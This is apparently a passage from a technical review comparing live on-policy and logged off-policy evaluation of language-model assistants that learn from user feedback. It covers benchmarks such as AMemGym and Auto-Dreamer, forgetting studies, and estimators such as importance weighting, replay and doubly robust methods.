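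Three times as much feedback raised COPE's score by only 0.16. The predicted scores may have made up for missing feedback. When Cao and colleagues trained the model without predicting scores or comments, it scored 3.36 at the 50% rate, compared with 4.69 for full COPE. Each user also had only a few preferences in each area, so a small number of comments may have been enough to reveal most of them.

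The results do not depend entirely on one simulator. With DeepSeek-V3 as the simulated user, scores were lower but COPE still came first. A human judge who compared 204 pairs of answers also preferred COPE to the method that combines a written profile with training.

The fixed order of tasks makes COPE's loop easy to repeat with other systems. It would also make an off-policy comparison straightforward. Researchers could record the original model's answers and the users' reactions, then feed them to the assistant in the same order. Cao and colleagues didn't run this comparison, so their results show that the assistant improved in a live loop, but not whether it needed live feedback to improve.

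### Learning from one's own experience or another model's

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) runs a similar loop with text-based games in place of users. The model has to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes in one game and push a box to a target in the other. It doesn't know the rules and has to work them out from short descriptions of what happened after each move.

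In each round, the model plays a set of games and writes down general lessons from them. A frozen copy then serves as a teacher, with the lessons in its prompt. The model trains to give the same answers as the teacher without seeing the lessons, by minimising:

L = average over words of KL( π(· | x, earlier words) ‖ π_teacher(· | e, x, earlier words) )

Here x is the game so far, e is the set of lessons, and KL measures how far the model's word probabilities are from the teacher's. The improved model then plays new games, and the next round starts with an empty set of lessons because the old lessons are now in the model's weights.

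Within each round, the model writes new moves during training, but in positions from games it has already played. This lets a company train on its own servers without access to the user's environment. It is also another way a test can fall between the on-policy and off-policy protocols.

The model's win rate rose as it collected lessons, then levelled off as the lessons filled its prompt. Training on the lessons raised the win rate further, and later rounds brought more gains. By the third round, the smallest model's responses on the frozen-lake game were also about 30% shorter. Dong and colleagues tested on 128 unseen maps with ten random seeds. They fixed the number of training steps in advance and always used the final version of the model, so they could not pick a version that happened to score well.

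They conclude that matching the lessons to the model that learns from them is critical. This supports collecting experience from the system under test rather than from another model, but it doesn't show how quickly a system's own log becomes outdated.

Dong and colleagues also found that written lessons worked much better than raw records of the games, but in MemoryBench, systems that extract or reorganise memories did no better than plain retrieval of dialogues. One reason may be that a game has fixed rules, so a lesson from one map usually holds on the next, while a complaint about one letter may not apply to another.

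### How the loop can go wrong

**Early errors can shape later feedback.** If a system misunderstands a complaint in a live loop, its next answers change, and users react to those answers. Their reactions may correct the error or make it worse. In an off-policy test, the log stays the same despite the misunderstanding. Errors can also spread through written lessons. In the games experiment, the model reads its earlier lessons before it writes new ones, so one false rule can affect the rest. Dong and colleagues repeat the process ten times with different random seeds and train on a mixture of the results, which makes the model less dependent on any one set.

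Another risk with COPE is that the model produces some of its own training scores. When users comment a quarter of the time, three quarters of the personalisation scores used in training are the model's own predictions. The model and the simulated user agreed on 73% of the pairs of test answers where both had a preference. New comments can correct the model's predictions, and every simulated user was almost certain to comment at some point. In a real service, many people never comment, so the model could keep training on wrong predictions about them.

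To see how much early events matter, a researcher can run the loop several times from the same starting point. If the final scores are far apart, one run is weak evidence about the system. The researcher can also add a batch of misleading feedback early on and measure how many updates the system takes to recover.

**The system may stop producing varied answers**, and users can react only to the answers they see. For example, if an assistant answers every question about a contract in two sentences, it gets no feedback on answers that also quote the relevant clause, even if users would prefer them. Ai and colleagues' settings make this more likely because the model always chooses the most probable next word. One advantage of the off-policy test is that a log from several other systems may contain more varied answers.

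Researchers can allow more variation in the training answers while keeping the test settings fixed. COPE and SLIFT also penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The penalty can slow the narrowing, but a strong one also limits what the model can learn.

Storing only complaints can cause a related problem. When Li and colleagues trained SLIFT's Specialist without examples of answers that needed no change, Qwen3-8B's score on the instruction-following test IFEval fell from 86.4 to 72.2, below the untrained model's 82.6. They suggest that the Specialist was changing answers that already followed the instructions. That experiment used a fixed log, but the risk grows in a live loop, because fewer answers need correction as the system improves. Researchers should therefore keep a sample of answers that needed no correction in the training data.

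**Training only on the latest feedback can cause forgetting.** Once the assistant learns to include notice periods, users stop mentioning them, so the latest batch has no feedback to reinforce the habit. The order of requests can make this worse. In COPE's test, all users go through the areas alphabetically, so each update covers at most four neighbouring areas. Users go through all the areas three times, which gives the model a chance to relearn what it has forgotten.

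Cao and colleagues found that the model largely kept its general abilities after all 51 updates. When they moved users to entirely new areas, the model's score dropped at first but recovered quickly. Dong and colleagues also used IFEval to test for forgetting and found that training on the model's own fresh answers preserved its other abilities better than off-policy training.

The usual remedy for forgetting is to mix old dialogues into each new batch, but this also brings back outdated feedback. A researcher can instead give the current system some of the old requests again and collect new reactions. If complaints about notice periods return, the system has forgotten what it learned and can relearn it from the new complaints. Repeating old requests leaves room for fewer new ones in each batch.

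## Whether the two tests rank systems the same way

A researcher who only wants to choose between systems needs the off-policy test to rank them in the same order as a live loop, but not to give the same scores. Few published studies make it possible to check whether the rankings match. Ai and colleagues ran both protocols but did not compare the rankings. Cheng and colleagues compared the rankings from the two protocols using their benchmark, AMemGym.

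### The comparison in AMemGym

AMemGym tests whether an assistant keeps track of a user's changing circumstances. GPT-4.1 plays 20 invented users, each with facts that matter for advice, such as where they work or how many people come to their monthly bridge evening. Some of these facts change over ten periods. Every conversation opens with a fixed line from the user that implies a few current facts. For example, a user who asks how to stay productive without a commute probably works from home. The user and the assistant then talk freely for a few turns.

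Each user also has ten multiple-choice questions, which makes 200 in all. The assistant answers them at 11 points in the history, and the right answer can change as the user's life does. Cheng and colleagues convert accuracy into a normalised memory score:

S_memory = (S − S_random) / (S_UB − S_random)

Here S is the system's accuracy, S_random is the accuracy of random guessing, and S_UB is the system's accuracy when the researchers put the true current facts in its prompt. If guessing gives 20%, the system scores 36%, and it would score 84% with the facts in its prompt, then its memory score is (36 − 20)/(84 − 20), or 0.25. The formula largely removes differences in how well models reason from facts they already have.

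Each system has its own conversations with users in the on-policy arm and is given GPT-4.1's conversations in the off-policy arm. Both arms use the same users and questions.

### How far the ranks move

Cheng and colleagues compared ten memory designs, all using gpt-4.1-mini. In seven of them, a model extracts notes from the conversation, stores them outside the prompt and retrieves the most relevant ones. The three numbers after "Notes" are the number of messages between updates, the number of recent messages kept in the prompt and the number of notes retrieved.

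| Design | On-policy score | Off-policy score | On-policy rank | Off-policy rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes 2/4/30 | .291 | .253 | 1 | 4 |
| Notes 2/8/30 | .278 | .271 | 2 | 2 |
| Notes 2/4/10 | .275 | .273 | 3 | 1 |
| Notes 4/4/30 | .262 | .229 | 4 | 7 |
| Notes 2/0/30 | .261 | .262 | 5 | 3 |
| Notes 2/4/50 | .251 | .248 | 6 | 5 |
| Notes 8/4/30 | .233 | .221 | 7 | 8 |
| Retrieval of raw text | .227 | .241 | 8 | 6 |
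| Whole conversation in prompt | .203 | .198 | 9 | 10 |
| Notes kept in prompt | .172 | .199 | 10 | 9 |

No design moves more than three places. Spearman's rank correlation summarises the agreement. It is 1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a system's two ranks and n is the number of systems. The squared differences add up to 34, so ρ is about 0.79.

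A developer who chose by the off-policy score would pick Notes 2/4/10. It scores .275 in live conversation, .016 below the best design's .291. A design picked at random would score about .046 below the best on average.

Cheng and colleagues also compared eight models with no added memory.

| Model | On-policy score | Off-policy score |
|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4 | .336 | .339 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | .327 | .317 |
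| gemini-2.5-flash-lite | .269 | .204 |
| gemini-2.0-flash | .244 | .214 |
| gpt-4.1 | .244 | .244 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | .203 | .198 |
| deepseek-v3 | .152 | .165 |
| gpt-4o-mini | .149 | .164 |

The on-policy and off-policy tests rank the systems in mostly the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.90, and the same system comes first in both. However, gemini-2.5-flash-lite drops from third on-policy to fifth off-policy. GPT-4.1 has the same score in both tests because the log consists of its own conversations, but it rises to third off-policy because two other models fall.

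### Whether the gaps justify a live test

Cheng and colleagues conclude that on-policy evaluation is necessary, but most of the gaps they base this on are small, and the comparison has no error bars. Elsewhere they report five on-policy runs for each of four plain models, and the standard deviations of the memory scores were between .003 and .010. The off-policy score of gemini-2.5-flash-lite is more than five standard deviations below its on-policy average of .258, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain that drop.

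The change in the order of the memory designs is less certain. If their scores vary as much as those of the plain models, the standard deviation of a difference between two designs is between .004 and .014. The .016 lost by choosing a design from the log could then be well beyond chance or little more than chance. Memory designs may vary more than plain models, because the model also decides what to write down. Five runs with the same users also can't show how the order would change with 20 different users.

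The warning about settings has a similar weakness. In live conversation, retrieving 30 notes scores better than retrieving 10, and keeping four recent messages in the prompt scores better than keeping eight. With the log, both results are reversed. Both reversals depend on Notes 2/4/30, whose score falls by .038 in the off-policy arm, more than any other design's. If it had scored .29 there, both reversals would disappear, so one unusual run could have caused them. More frequent updates give better scores in both arms.

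The design of the simulated user also limits what the live arm can measure. After the opening line, the user may not reveal any fact that the questions cover, even if the assistant asks. An assistant therefore gains nothing by asking good questions, although that is one of the main reasons to test live. Both arms use the same opening lines, so every system receives the same evidence about the user, and only the rest of the conversation differs, including the assistant's replies and the follow-ups they prompt. Live conversations ranged from about 60,000 to 140,000 tokens depending on the model, so some systems may have had more text to search for the same facts. Cheng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

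The AMemGym result therefore applies well to assistants that need to remember what users mention in passing. It is weaker evidence about learning from criticism, because what users criticize depends on the assistant's answer. For example, a user complains about a missing date only if the assistant left it out. The on-policy and off-policy rankings could differ more in a test of learning from criticism than they did in AMemGym.

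Cheng and colleagues did test feedback in a smaller experiment, but only live. The system that keeps notes in its prompt repeatedly rewrote its own instructions about what to remember. Its memory score rose from .172 to .197 when it saw only the questions. When it also saw its own answers and the correct ones, it failed less often to write facts down, but its score was still .197.

### Why a log and a live loop can disagree

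A feedback log is partly out of date, and it contains no complaints about faults the system has developed since the log was recorded. Two systems can therefore learn equally well from it, yet one can serve users worse because it develops a new fault as it learns.

A log also can't show how an assistant's questions change what users say next. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a small mathematical example in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, adapted here to a help desk. Assistant A always opens by asking about billing and treats the user's reply as a billing problem. Assistant B does the same with login. In a log where half the replies concern billing and half login, each assistant is wrong half the time, so they tie on the test.

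In live use, the opening question affects the reply. The table gives two possible groups of users.

| | Login replies after A's question | Login replies after B's question | A's error rate | B's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0% | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| Second group | 75% | 100% | 75% | 0% |

System A is perfect with the first group and system B is perfect with the second, but they tie on the log in both cases. A larger log of the same kind would not help, because it would still lack information on how users respond to each opening question. The example proves that a reversal is possible, but not that it is common.

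Small errors can also build up in a live loop. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, gave small Qwen3 models 30 tasks a day on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and on a customer-service benchmark. Each night, the model trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes. In one version, the judge was a separate frozen model that read only the user's request and reaction. It mistook only 2.9% of negative reactions for approval on held-out data, but it did much worse in the live loop because some simulated users politely thanked the assistant for trying and gave up. The judge accepted these failures as successes, and three of five runs collapsed after the first night's training.

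An improved judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to runs trained on the true outcomes. By day 60, those four had fallen to the level of models that judged their own work. Their lessons were still mostly correct, but too few attempts qualified as lessons to sustain the improvement. The ranking from a live test therefore also depends on how long the test runs, since these judges would have ranked differently after two weeks than after two months.

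Kongsilp did not run the same learning methods on a fixed log, so the study doesn't measure how much of the damage came from compounding. Across 97 two-week runs, the share of failures among the accepted lessons predicted the final result, with a rank correlation of −0.81. Researchers can check that share during a live test, before performance falls.

### Training on one's own answers or another model's

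Some methods that update a model's weights train it to imitate the answers recorded in the log, or improved versions of them. If another model wrote those answers, the training may damage abilities unrelated to the feedback. A system that only stores notes does not face this risk, so an off-policy test could rank it above a weight-training system that would do better in live use.

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested whether a model forgets less when it learns from its own answers. None used feedback from real users, and they mostly trained models on tasks where a program can check the answer. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning on a larger model's correct answers with reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on answers it has just generated. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average loss on other tasks, in percentage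 points. A negative loss is a slight improvement.

| Model and trained task | Larger model's answers: gain | Loss elsewhere | Own fresh answers: gain | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
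| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Reinforcement learning also differs from fine-tuning in other ways, such as learning from wrong answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) separated the two factors by training models on either their own or external answers, with and without wrong answers. Models trained on their own answers forgot less in both cases, and including wrong answers made little difference.

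Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on its own answers. When they collected all the answers before training, the model still forgot a lot. When they collected new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing and did at least as well on the trained task. In a feedback test, the first setup resembles learning from an outdated log of the system's own answers, and the second resembles the on-policy loop. For this kind of training, then, a log from the system's initial state may not be close enough to the on-policy loop.

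Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far the model's answers on the new task move from its original ones, as measured by KL divergence. They found that the model forgets more when this distance is larger. In a toy experiment with images of digits, they built a fixed set of correct labels as close as possible to the model's original predictions. Training on this set caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the data doesn't have to be freshly sampled from the model if it is close enough to what the model would have produced.

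The relationship with distance did not always hold in experiments by Chen and colleagues. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two methods moved a model almost equally far by a different measure of distance, but the model kept 83% of its earlier performance with one and 95% with the other. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers an explanation other than distance. In its simplified mathematical model, the learner fits the writer's style as well as the answers, and this can shift its decisions on earlier tasks even when every recorded answer is correct.

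Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, 2026) challenge the idea that models generally learn better from their own answers. They trained small models to match a larger model's word probabilities on text written by either the small or the larger model, with other settings unchanged. The best average accuracy was 72% with the small model's own text and 73% with the larger model's. Forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. At the lower rate, performance on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points, while at the higher rate it fell by 11 to 14 points. However, training on the small model's own text helped it generalise to harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle.

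Chen and colleagues had also found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but fine-tuning then learned less of the new task. Piskorz and colleagues may have avoided this problem because they trained on the larger model's probabilities for every possible next word. A user's complaint contains far less information than those probabilities, so the results of Chen and colleagues are probably the better guide to learning from feedback. Because the two results disagree, it is worth trying several learning rates in both protocols. If a researcher uses one rate tuned for the live loop, off-policy training may look harmful only because its updates are too large.

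A poor match can also reduce what a model learns. In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a model trained on fresh samples of its own learned to give shorter answers with little loss of accuracy. When it was trained on a fixed dataset with the same objective, its answers became only slightly shorter and much less accurate.

A weight-training system can avoid part of the problem by answering the logged requests itself and training on those answers. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) used this idea when training models on a series of tasks. Without replay, Qwen2.5-7B's scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 13.93 points. When the model also trained on its own replayed answers, equal in amount to 10% of the old data, the drop was only 0.65 points. Researchers comparing protocols should therefore report whether each method trains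 on the logged answers or the system's own. They should also test unrelated abilities, because the held-out set may not reveal damage to them.

### What a shared log can isolate

A shared log is the better choice when the researcher wants to know which learning method is better, rather than which complete system will do best in service. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that any claim about the effect of a memory policy requires everything else in the evaluation to match, and a live loop cannot meet that condition.

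Researchers can also edit a log. *ReplayLens* (2026) changes how recorded experience relates to memory, rebuilds the memory from the same starting state with the same writing procedure, and compares the agent's later decisions. In a live loop, changing an event would also change what happened after it.

If two systems have each completed a live run, swapping their logs can help distinguish between the ability to learn and the ability to draw out useful feedback. Each system learns once from its own log and once from the other's, starting afresh each time. The following scores are invented.

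| | Learns from A's log | Learns from B's log |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| System B | 0.66 | 0.56 |

System B learns more than A from either log, but both systems do better with A's log, so A scores higher (0.60 to 0.56) when each learns from its own feedback. A is the better choice for a developer who has to deploy one of them unchanged, but a developer who can modify them might combine B's learning method with A's way of talking to users. In real tests, the same log may not be best for both systems, because a system may learn best from feedback on its own answers.

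### Live and fixed rankings in Auto-Dreamer

*Auto-Dreamer* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten memory methods in a live stream and a fixed-memory experiment. The paper's own method, also called Auto-Dreamer, periodically rewrites groups of notes into a smaller set of general lessons. The agents do household tasks in ALFWorld and science experiments in ScienceWorld, both text simulations without users.

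In the live stream, memory starts empty and grows as the agent works. In the other experiment, each method starts from the same bank of notes, processes it once and is then tested on new tasks. Ye and colleagues added this experiment because a live score combines the effects of note quality, competition between notes during retrieval, the timing of updates and the agent's decisions. The table gives success rates for some of the methods.

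| Method | ALFWorld, live | ALFWorld, fixed bank | ScienceWorld, live | ScienceWorld, fixed bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 30.8% | 24.5% | 28.7% | 29.6% |
| Auto-Dreamer | 60.2% | 72.7% | 41.1% | 44.3% |
| UMEM | 58.4% | 54.2% | 34.1% | 29.3% |
| ExpeL | 33.6% | 70.1% | 28.3% | 38.1% |
| Mem0 | 30.6% | 66.1% | 26.8% | 42.0% |
| ReasoningBank | 31.1% | 43.8% | 30.9% | 25.0% |

The fixed bank matches the live ranking only in first place, although Ye and colleagues write that it reproduces the ranking. Across all ten methods, the rank correlation is about 0.35 on ALFWorld and −0.12 on ScienceWorld. Mem0 comes last in the live ScienceWorld stream but second with the fixed bank. UMEM comes second in both live streams but seventh and eighth with the fixed bank.

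Part of this disagreement may be chance, since most live ScienceWorld scores lie within a few points of each other. But Mem0 shows a large change, from 12.4 points above no memory with the fixed bank to 1.9 points below it in the live stream. The size of its memory may be one reason. Mem0 finished the ScienceWorld live stream with about 90,000 tokens of notes, compared with 1,600 in the fixed-bank experiment, so retrieval had to find the useful notes among far more text. The live score also includes early tasks, when the memory held almost nothing.

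The two experiments differ in more than whether the memory is live. The no-memory scores show that the test tasks are also different. Ye and colleagues say that methods without a separate consolidation step use the initial bank unchanged, but two of these methods, Reflexion and AWM, have different bank sizes and scores, so they must have processed the material differently. The low correlations therefore cannot show how much rankings change when only the source of the experience changes, but they do show that a method's success with a small, ready-made memory poorly predicts its performance with a growing one.

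The choice of task can affect rankings as much as the protocol does. In *Harness the Memory*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven memory methods identical interaction histories. With Qwen3-32B, a method that stores facts as a graph ranked first of ten on questions about long conversations but eighth on a test of learning from examples in the conversation. The rank correlation between those two tests is about 0.1, compared with 0.79 between the two arms of AMemGym.

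These results support using a log to shortlist systems when a developer has many candidates, then testing the shortlist live. In AMemGym, the best live design ranked fourth off-policy, so a shortlist of three would have missed it. The shortlisting test should use the same kind of task as the live service and enough experience to fill the memory to a realistic size.

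## Correcting a log for the difference between systems

Some statistical methods are meant to turn a log of one system's answers into a fair test of another system, so that a developer can skip the live run. They work well for programs that choose among a few options, such as news articles to feature, but mostly fail for assistants that write free text.

### Weighting the logged responses

Let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the logging system gives response y to request x, π(y | x) the same probability for a new system, and r(x, y) the user's rating. The new system's average rating is

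V(π) = E over x of Σ_y π(y | x) · r(x, y)

The log contains responses from π₀, so we multiply and divide each term by π₀(y | x):

V(π) = E over x of Σ_y π₀(y | x) · [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] · r(x, y)

This is now an average over the logging system's responses, with each rating multiplied by the weight w = π(y | x) / π₀(y | x). A researcher with n logged ratings can therefore estimate V(π) as (1/n) Σ wᵢrᵢ, a method called importance weighting.

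Suppose the logging system gives a short answer 20% of the time and a long one 80% of the time, and the new system does the reverse. Users like 90% of the short answers and 50% of the long ones. The unweighted like rate in the log is 0.58. Short answers get a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and long ones 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the weighted average is 0.2 × 4 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.82, which is the like rate the new system would get.

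The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives two conditions for correcting a log by reweighting. The researcher must know how likely the logging system was to choose each option, and every option must have had some chance of appearing in the log. If the logging system never gave short answers, the log contains no ratings of them to reweight.

### Replaying a log to a system that learns

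Importance weighting in this form cannot score a system that learns as it goes. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, dealt with this at Yahoo!, where a program picks an article for each visitor to the front page and learns from clicks. For some visitors, the site picked the article at random and logged the result. The researchers then replayed this log to a new learning program:

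1. The program reads the visitor's details from the next logged event and picks an article.
2. If it picks the article that the visitor actually saw, it receives the recorded reaction and learns from it, and the event counts towards its score.
3. Otherwise, the researchers discard the event and the program learns nothing from it.

With K articles to choose from, each event has a 1/K chance of surviving, whatever the program has learned so far. Li, Chu and colleagues prove that any sequence of surviving events is exactly as likely as it would be in live use. The method is therefore a valid test of a learning program, but it needs a lot of data. Yahoo! had about 20 articles available at a time, so only about 2 million of its 40 million events would survive.

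A valid method can still give a misleading result on a single run. Li, Chu and colleagues describe a program that permanently chooses one of two options based on its first visitor. If only one option ever earns clicks, the program's expected score is 0.5, but every run scores either 0 or 1, however long the log is. Averaging several runs on different data solves this.

They also compared replay with live results. Yahoo! sometimes forced an article onto the page, which changed the live click rates, so they checked whether the ratio of replayed to live clicks was the same for different programs. The ratio was nearly the same for a simple program and one that grouped visitors by age and gender (a slope of 1.019 over 16 days). The slope was 1.113 for the simple program and a fully personalised one, which suggests that replay could misjudge a comparison between those two by around 10%.

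Replay also limits how much feedback a program can learn from. A log of 1,000 events with ten options gives it only about 100 reactions, so a slow learner that would eventually win can lose the test. Nicol, Mary and Preux (2014), in *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques*, point out that a longer log does not help if the options keep changing. News articles last between a few hours and two days, and replay gives the program only a fraction of the real number of visitors in that time. They therefore draw events repeatedly from the log to build one K times as long, and add a little random noise to the visitors' details so that the program does not memorise repeated events. This is easy with a detail such as age, but there is no obvious way to add such noise to a written complaint.

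Few companies choose options uniformly at random, and replay discards even more data when some options are rare in the log. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2012), in *Sample-efficient Nonstationary Policy Evaluation for Contextual Bandits*, tested a program that chose among four options and updated after every 15 examples. The standard replay method could build only one complete history of 300 steps from about 32,000 logged events.

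Dudík and colleagues' own method keeps more events and accepts a small bias in return. It also predicts the reward r̂ for every option and uses the log to correct the predictions. For a program that would choose π(x) where the log has option a, reward r and logging probability p, the basic estimate is

r̂(x, π(x)) + (r − r̂(x, a)) · 1[π(x) = a] / p

where 1[π(x) = a] is 1 if the choices match and 0 if they don't. This estimate is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the predictions or the logging probabilities are right. With a cautious setting, the new method halved the typical error, from 0.018 to 0.009. With a looser setting, the error rose to 0.095. An event that the method wrongly keeps affects everything the program learns afterwards, so small biases can accumulate over a long run.

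### Why free text defeats both methods

Replay requires the new system to give exactly the logged response. If the system has a 90% chance of matching the log at each token, its chance of matching a full 200-token response is 0.9²⁰⁰, or about one in 1.4 billion.

Importance weighting does not need an exact match, but its weights become extremely uneven. A response's weight is the product of the weights of its tokens. The average weight is always 1, so the unevenness shows in the average squared weight. The usual measure of how much information remains is the effective sample size:

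n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ² ≈ n / E[w²]

If all the weights are equal, n_eff is n. If one response has nearly all the weight, n_eff is close to 1.

Suppose the squared weight averages 1.05 per token. A small difference between systems can produce this, such as changing a 50–50 choice between two words to 61–39. Over 200 independent tokens, the average squared weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, so a log of 100,000 dialogues carries only as much information as about six. Real tokens are not independent, so the exact number will differ, but it is hard to avoid multiplying weights across tokens. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) notes that limiting the largest weights makes estimates steadier but adds bias.

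Measurements on real text are about as bad. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) used responses by Llama 3.3 70B to 4,961 requests from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, to evaluate four other configurations. The last column of the table shows the share of logged responses that would be typical of the new system. By the same definition, 90% of the new system's own responses are typical.

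| New system | Effective sample, raw weights | Effective sample, smoothed weights | Typical responses in log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model and prompt | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Different system prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% |
| Deliberately unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% |

With a different system prompt, the log's effective sample size was about 30 responses. Even for the identical system, it was only 26% of the log's actual size, although all the weights should have been 1. Landesberg and Narayan suspect errors in the probabilities, which they had to recompute from the finished text through a commercial interface. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size, but the method still put pairs of systems in the right order only 47% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. Smoothing cannot add responses that the log lacks, so a high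 effective sample size is not enough to show that an estimate is sound.

A long series of decisions also sharply reduces the effective sample size. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026) evaluated a language model's treatment choices using the records of 500 patients. The effective sample size was 2.1, even with 89% of the stepwise weights capped.

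The second condition often fails because many assistants always choose the most probable next word, as in Ai and colleagues' tests. Each request then has only one possible response, and every other response has a logging probability of zero. Top-p sampling, a common setting, can also break the condition, because it excludes the least likely words at each step and a new system might use one of them. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes two fixes for this in training: switching off the restriction when generating responses, or applying the same restriction to the new system. With the second fix, an evaluation would measure a restricted version of the new system, not the one users would get.

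Machine translation researchers met this problem years earlier. In *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) observed that commercial systems show only their most probable translation. In simulations, they still improved a translation system using such logs, by up to 2 points on the standard quality score BLEU. A log can therefore be useful for training even if it can't show how well another system would do.

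Written criticism is also harder to correct by weighting than ratings are, because it can't be averaged. A weight changes how much a complaint counts but not its wording, which a system needs in order to learn from it. In the earlier example, a user complained that an answer about a notice period was too long. Once the assistant has learned to answer briefly, that complaint should get a weight near zero, but no weight can turn it into a complaint about the missing date.

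### Comparing a few candidate responses

One way around the problem is to treat each response as a choice from a small, fixed set instead of as free text. Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, assume that each request has L possible responses. The logging system shows the user a ranked list of K of them, and the user reorders the list by preference. The researchers then estimate how often a new system would rank the user's favourite first.

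Weighting whole ranked lists is wasteful because seven responses can appear in 5,040 orders. Bhargava and colleagues assume that a user's preference depends on which responses are on the list, not on their order, so they weight the set instead. If the list always includes all L candidates, only one set is possible and no weighting is needed. For example, if a user prefers draft A to draft B and the new system would rank A first with probability 0.7, that request contributes 0.7 to the average.

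For a language model, one proposal is to take the L most frequent responses to each request and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. This suits an assistant that picks from approved replies. For open-ended writing, the estimate applies to a system limited to those L responses, which may be very different from the one a developer wants to release.

Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, let the new system write freely and match its responses to the log by meaning, so they need no token probabilities. A panel of small judge models scores the new responses. To correct the judges, the method looks at their errors on logged responses that people have rated, and gives more weight to those closest in meaning to the new ones:

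V̂(π) = average judge score on new responses + Σ wᵢ (human ratingᵢ − judge scoreᵢ)

The researchers used human votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often people would prefer a model's response to an opponent's. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 41.4 | 27.2 |
| Doubly robust | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| OTROPE | 4.9 | 1.0 |
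| DeepSeek-V3.1 as the only judge | 15.3 | 22.8 |

This is a large improvement, but an error of 5 points could still hide a modest gain from learning. With only 800 human ratings, the error for GPT-3.5 Turbo was 4.5 points. The method also assumes that the judges make similar errors on responses with similar meanings. This may not hold when, for example, two summaries of a contract differ only in the notice period, because a judge might miss the mistake that matters most to the user. Xiang and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

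### Letting a model stand in for the users

A reward model trained on logged ratings can score any new response, so a researcher can use it to run the whole on-policy loop without users. The results then depend on whether the reward model stays accurate as the system changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the original system's responses can be wrong for the updated one, even with unlimited data. It proposes retraining the reward model with importance weights as the system changes. This method improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks, but it again requires the logging probabilities.

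This error does not always occur. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a learned reward stayed accurate throughout training on 25,600 samples per run, and its average never exceeded the model's true accuracy. But an answer key defined correctness on those tasks, so its meaning did not change during training, and user satisfaction has no such key.

Landesberg and Narayan tested a direct check for such errors. They had a cheap judge model score fresh responses from each system, then used a small sample of more reliable ratings to calibrate its scores. This method ranked 94% of pairs of systems correctly, compared with 38% for ordinary importance weighting. Because the more reliable ratings came from GPT-5, the result shows that a cheap model can predict an expensive model's ratings, but it doesn't establish that either model can predict users' judgments.

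The conversion worked for three of the four new systems, but for the deliberately unhelpful one it produced a score 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. Landesberg and Narayan recommend collecting 50 to 200 reliable ratings of each new system's responses to detect such errors. In a learning test, that means going back to users after important updates, so the log reduces the need for fresh feedback but does not remove it.

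A reward model also returns only a number, so a system that learns from written criticism would still need a user simulator.

### Logging a few random alternatives

A company that controls its own logging can prepare for later evaluations by having the assistant choose at random among a few options on a small share of requests. For example, it could choose between a short and a long answer, or between answering right away and asking a question first. If the log records the choice and its probability, importance weighting and replay both work for that choice.

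*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* evaluated the coach's choice of tool and style instead of its exact words. Having fewer options to compare helped keep extreme weights rare, and at most 0.29% of the weights reached their cap of 50. The researchers had not recorded the logging probabilities at the time, so they had to estimate them afterwards. They also evaluated each turn separately and do not claim to measure a policy's long-term effect.

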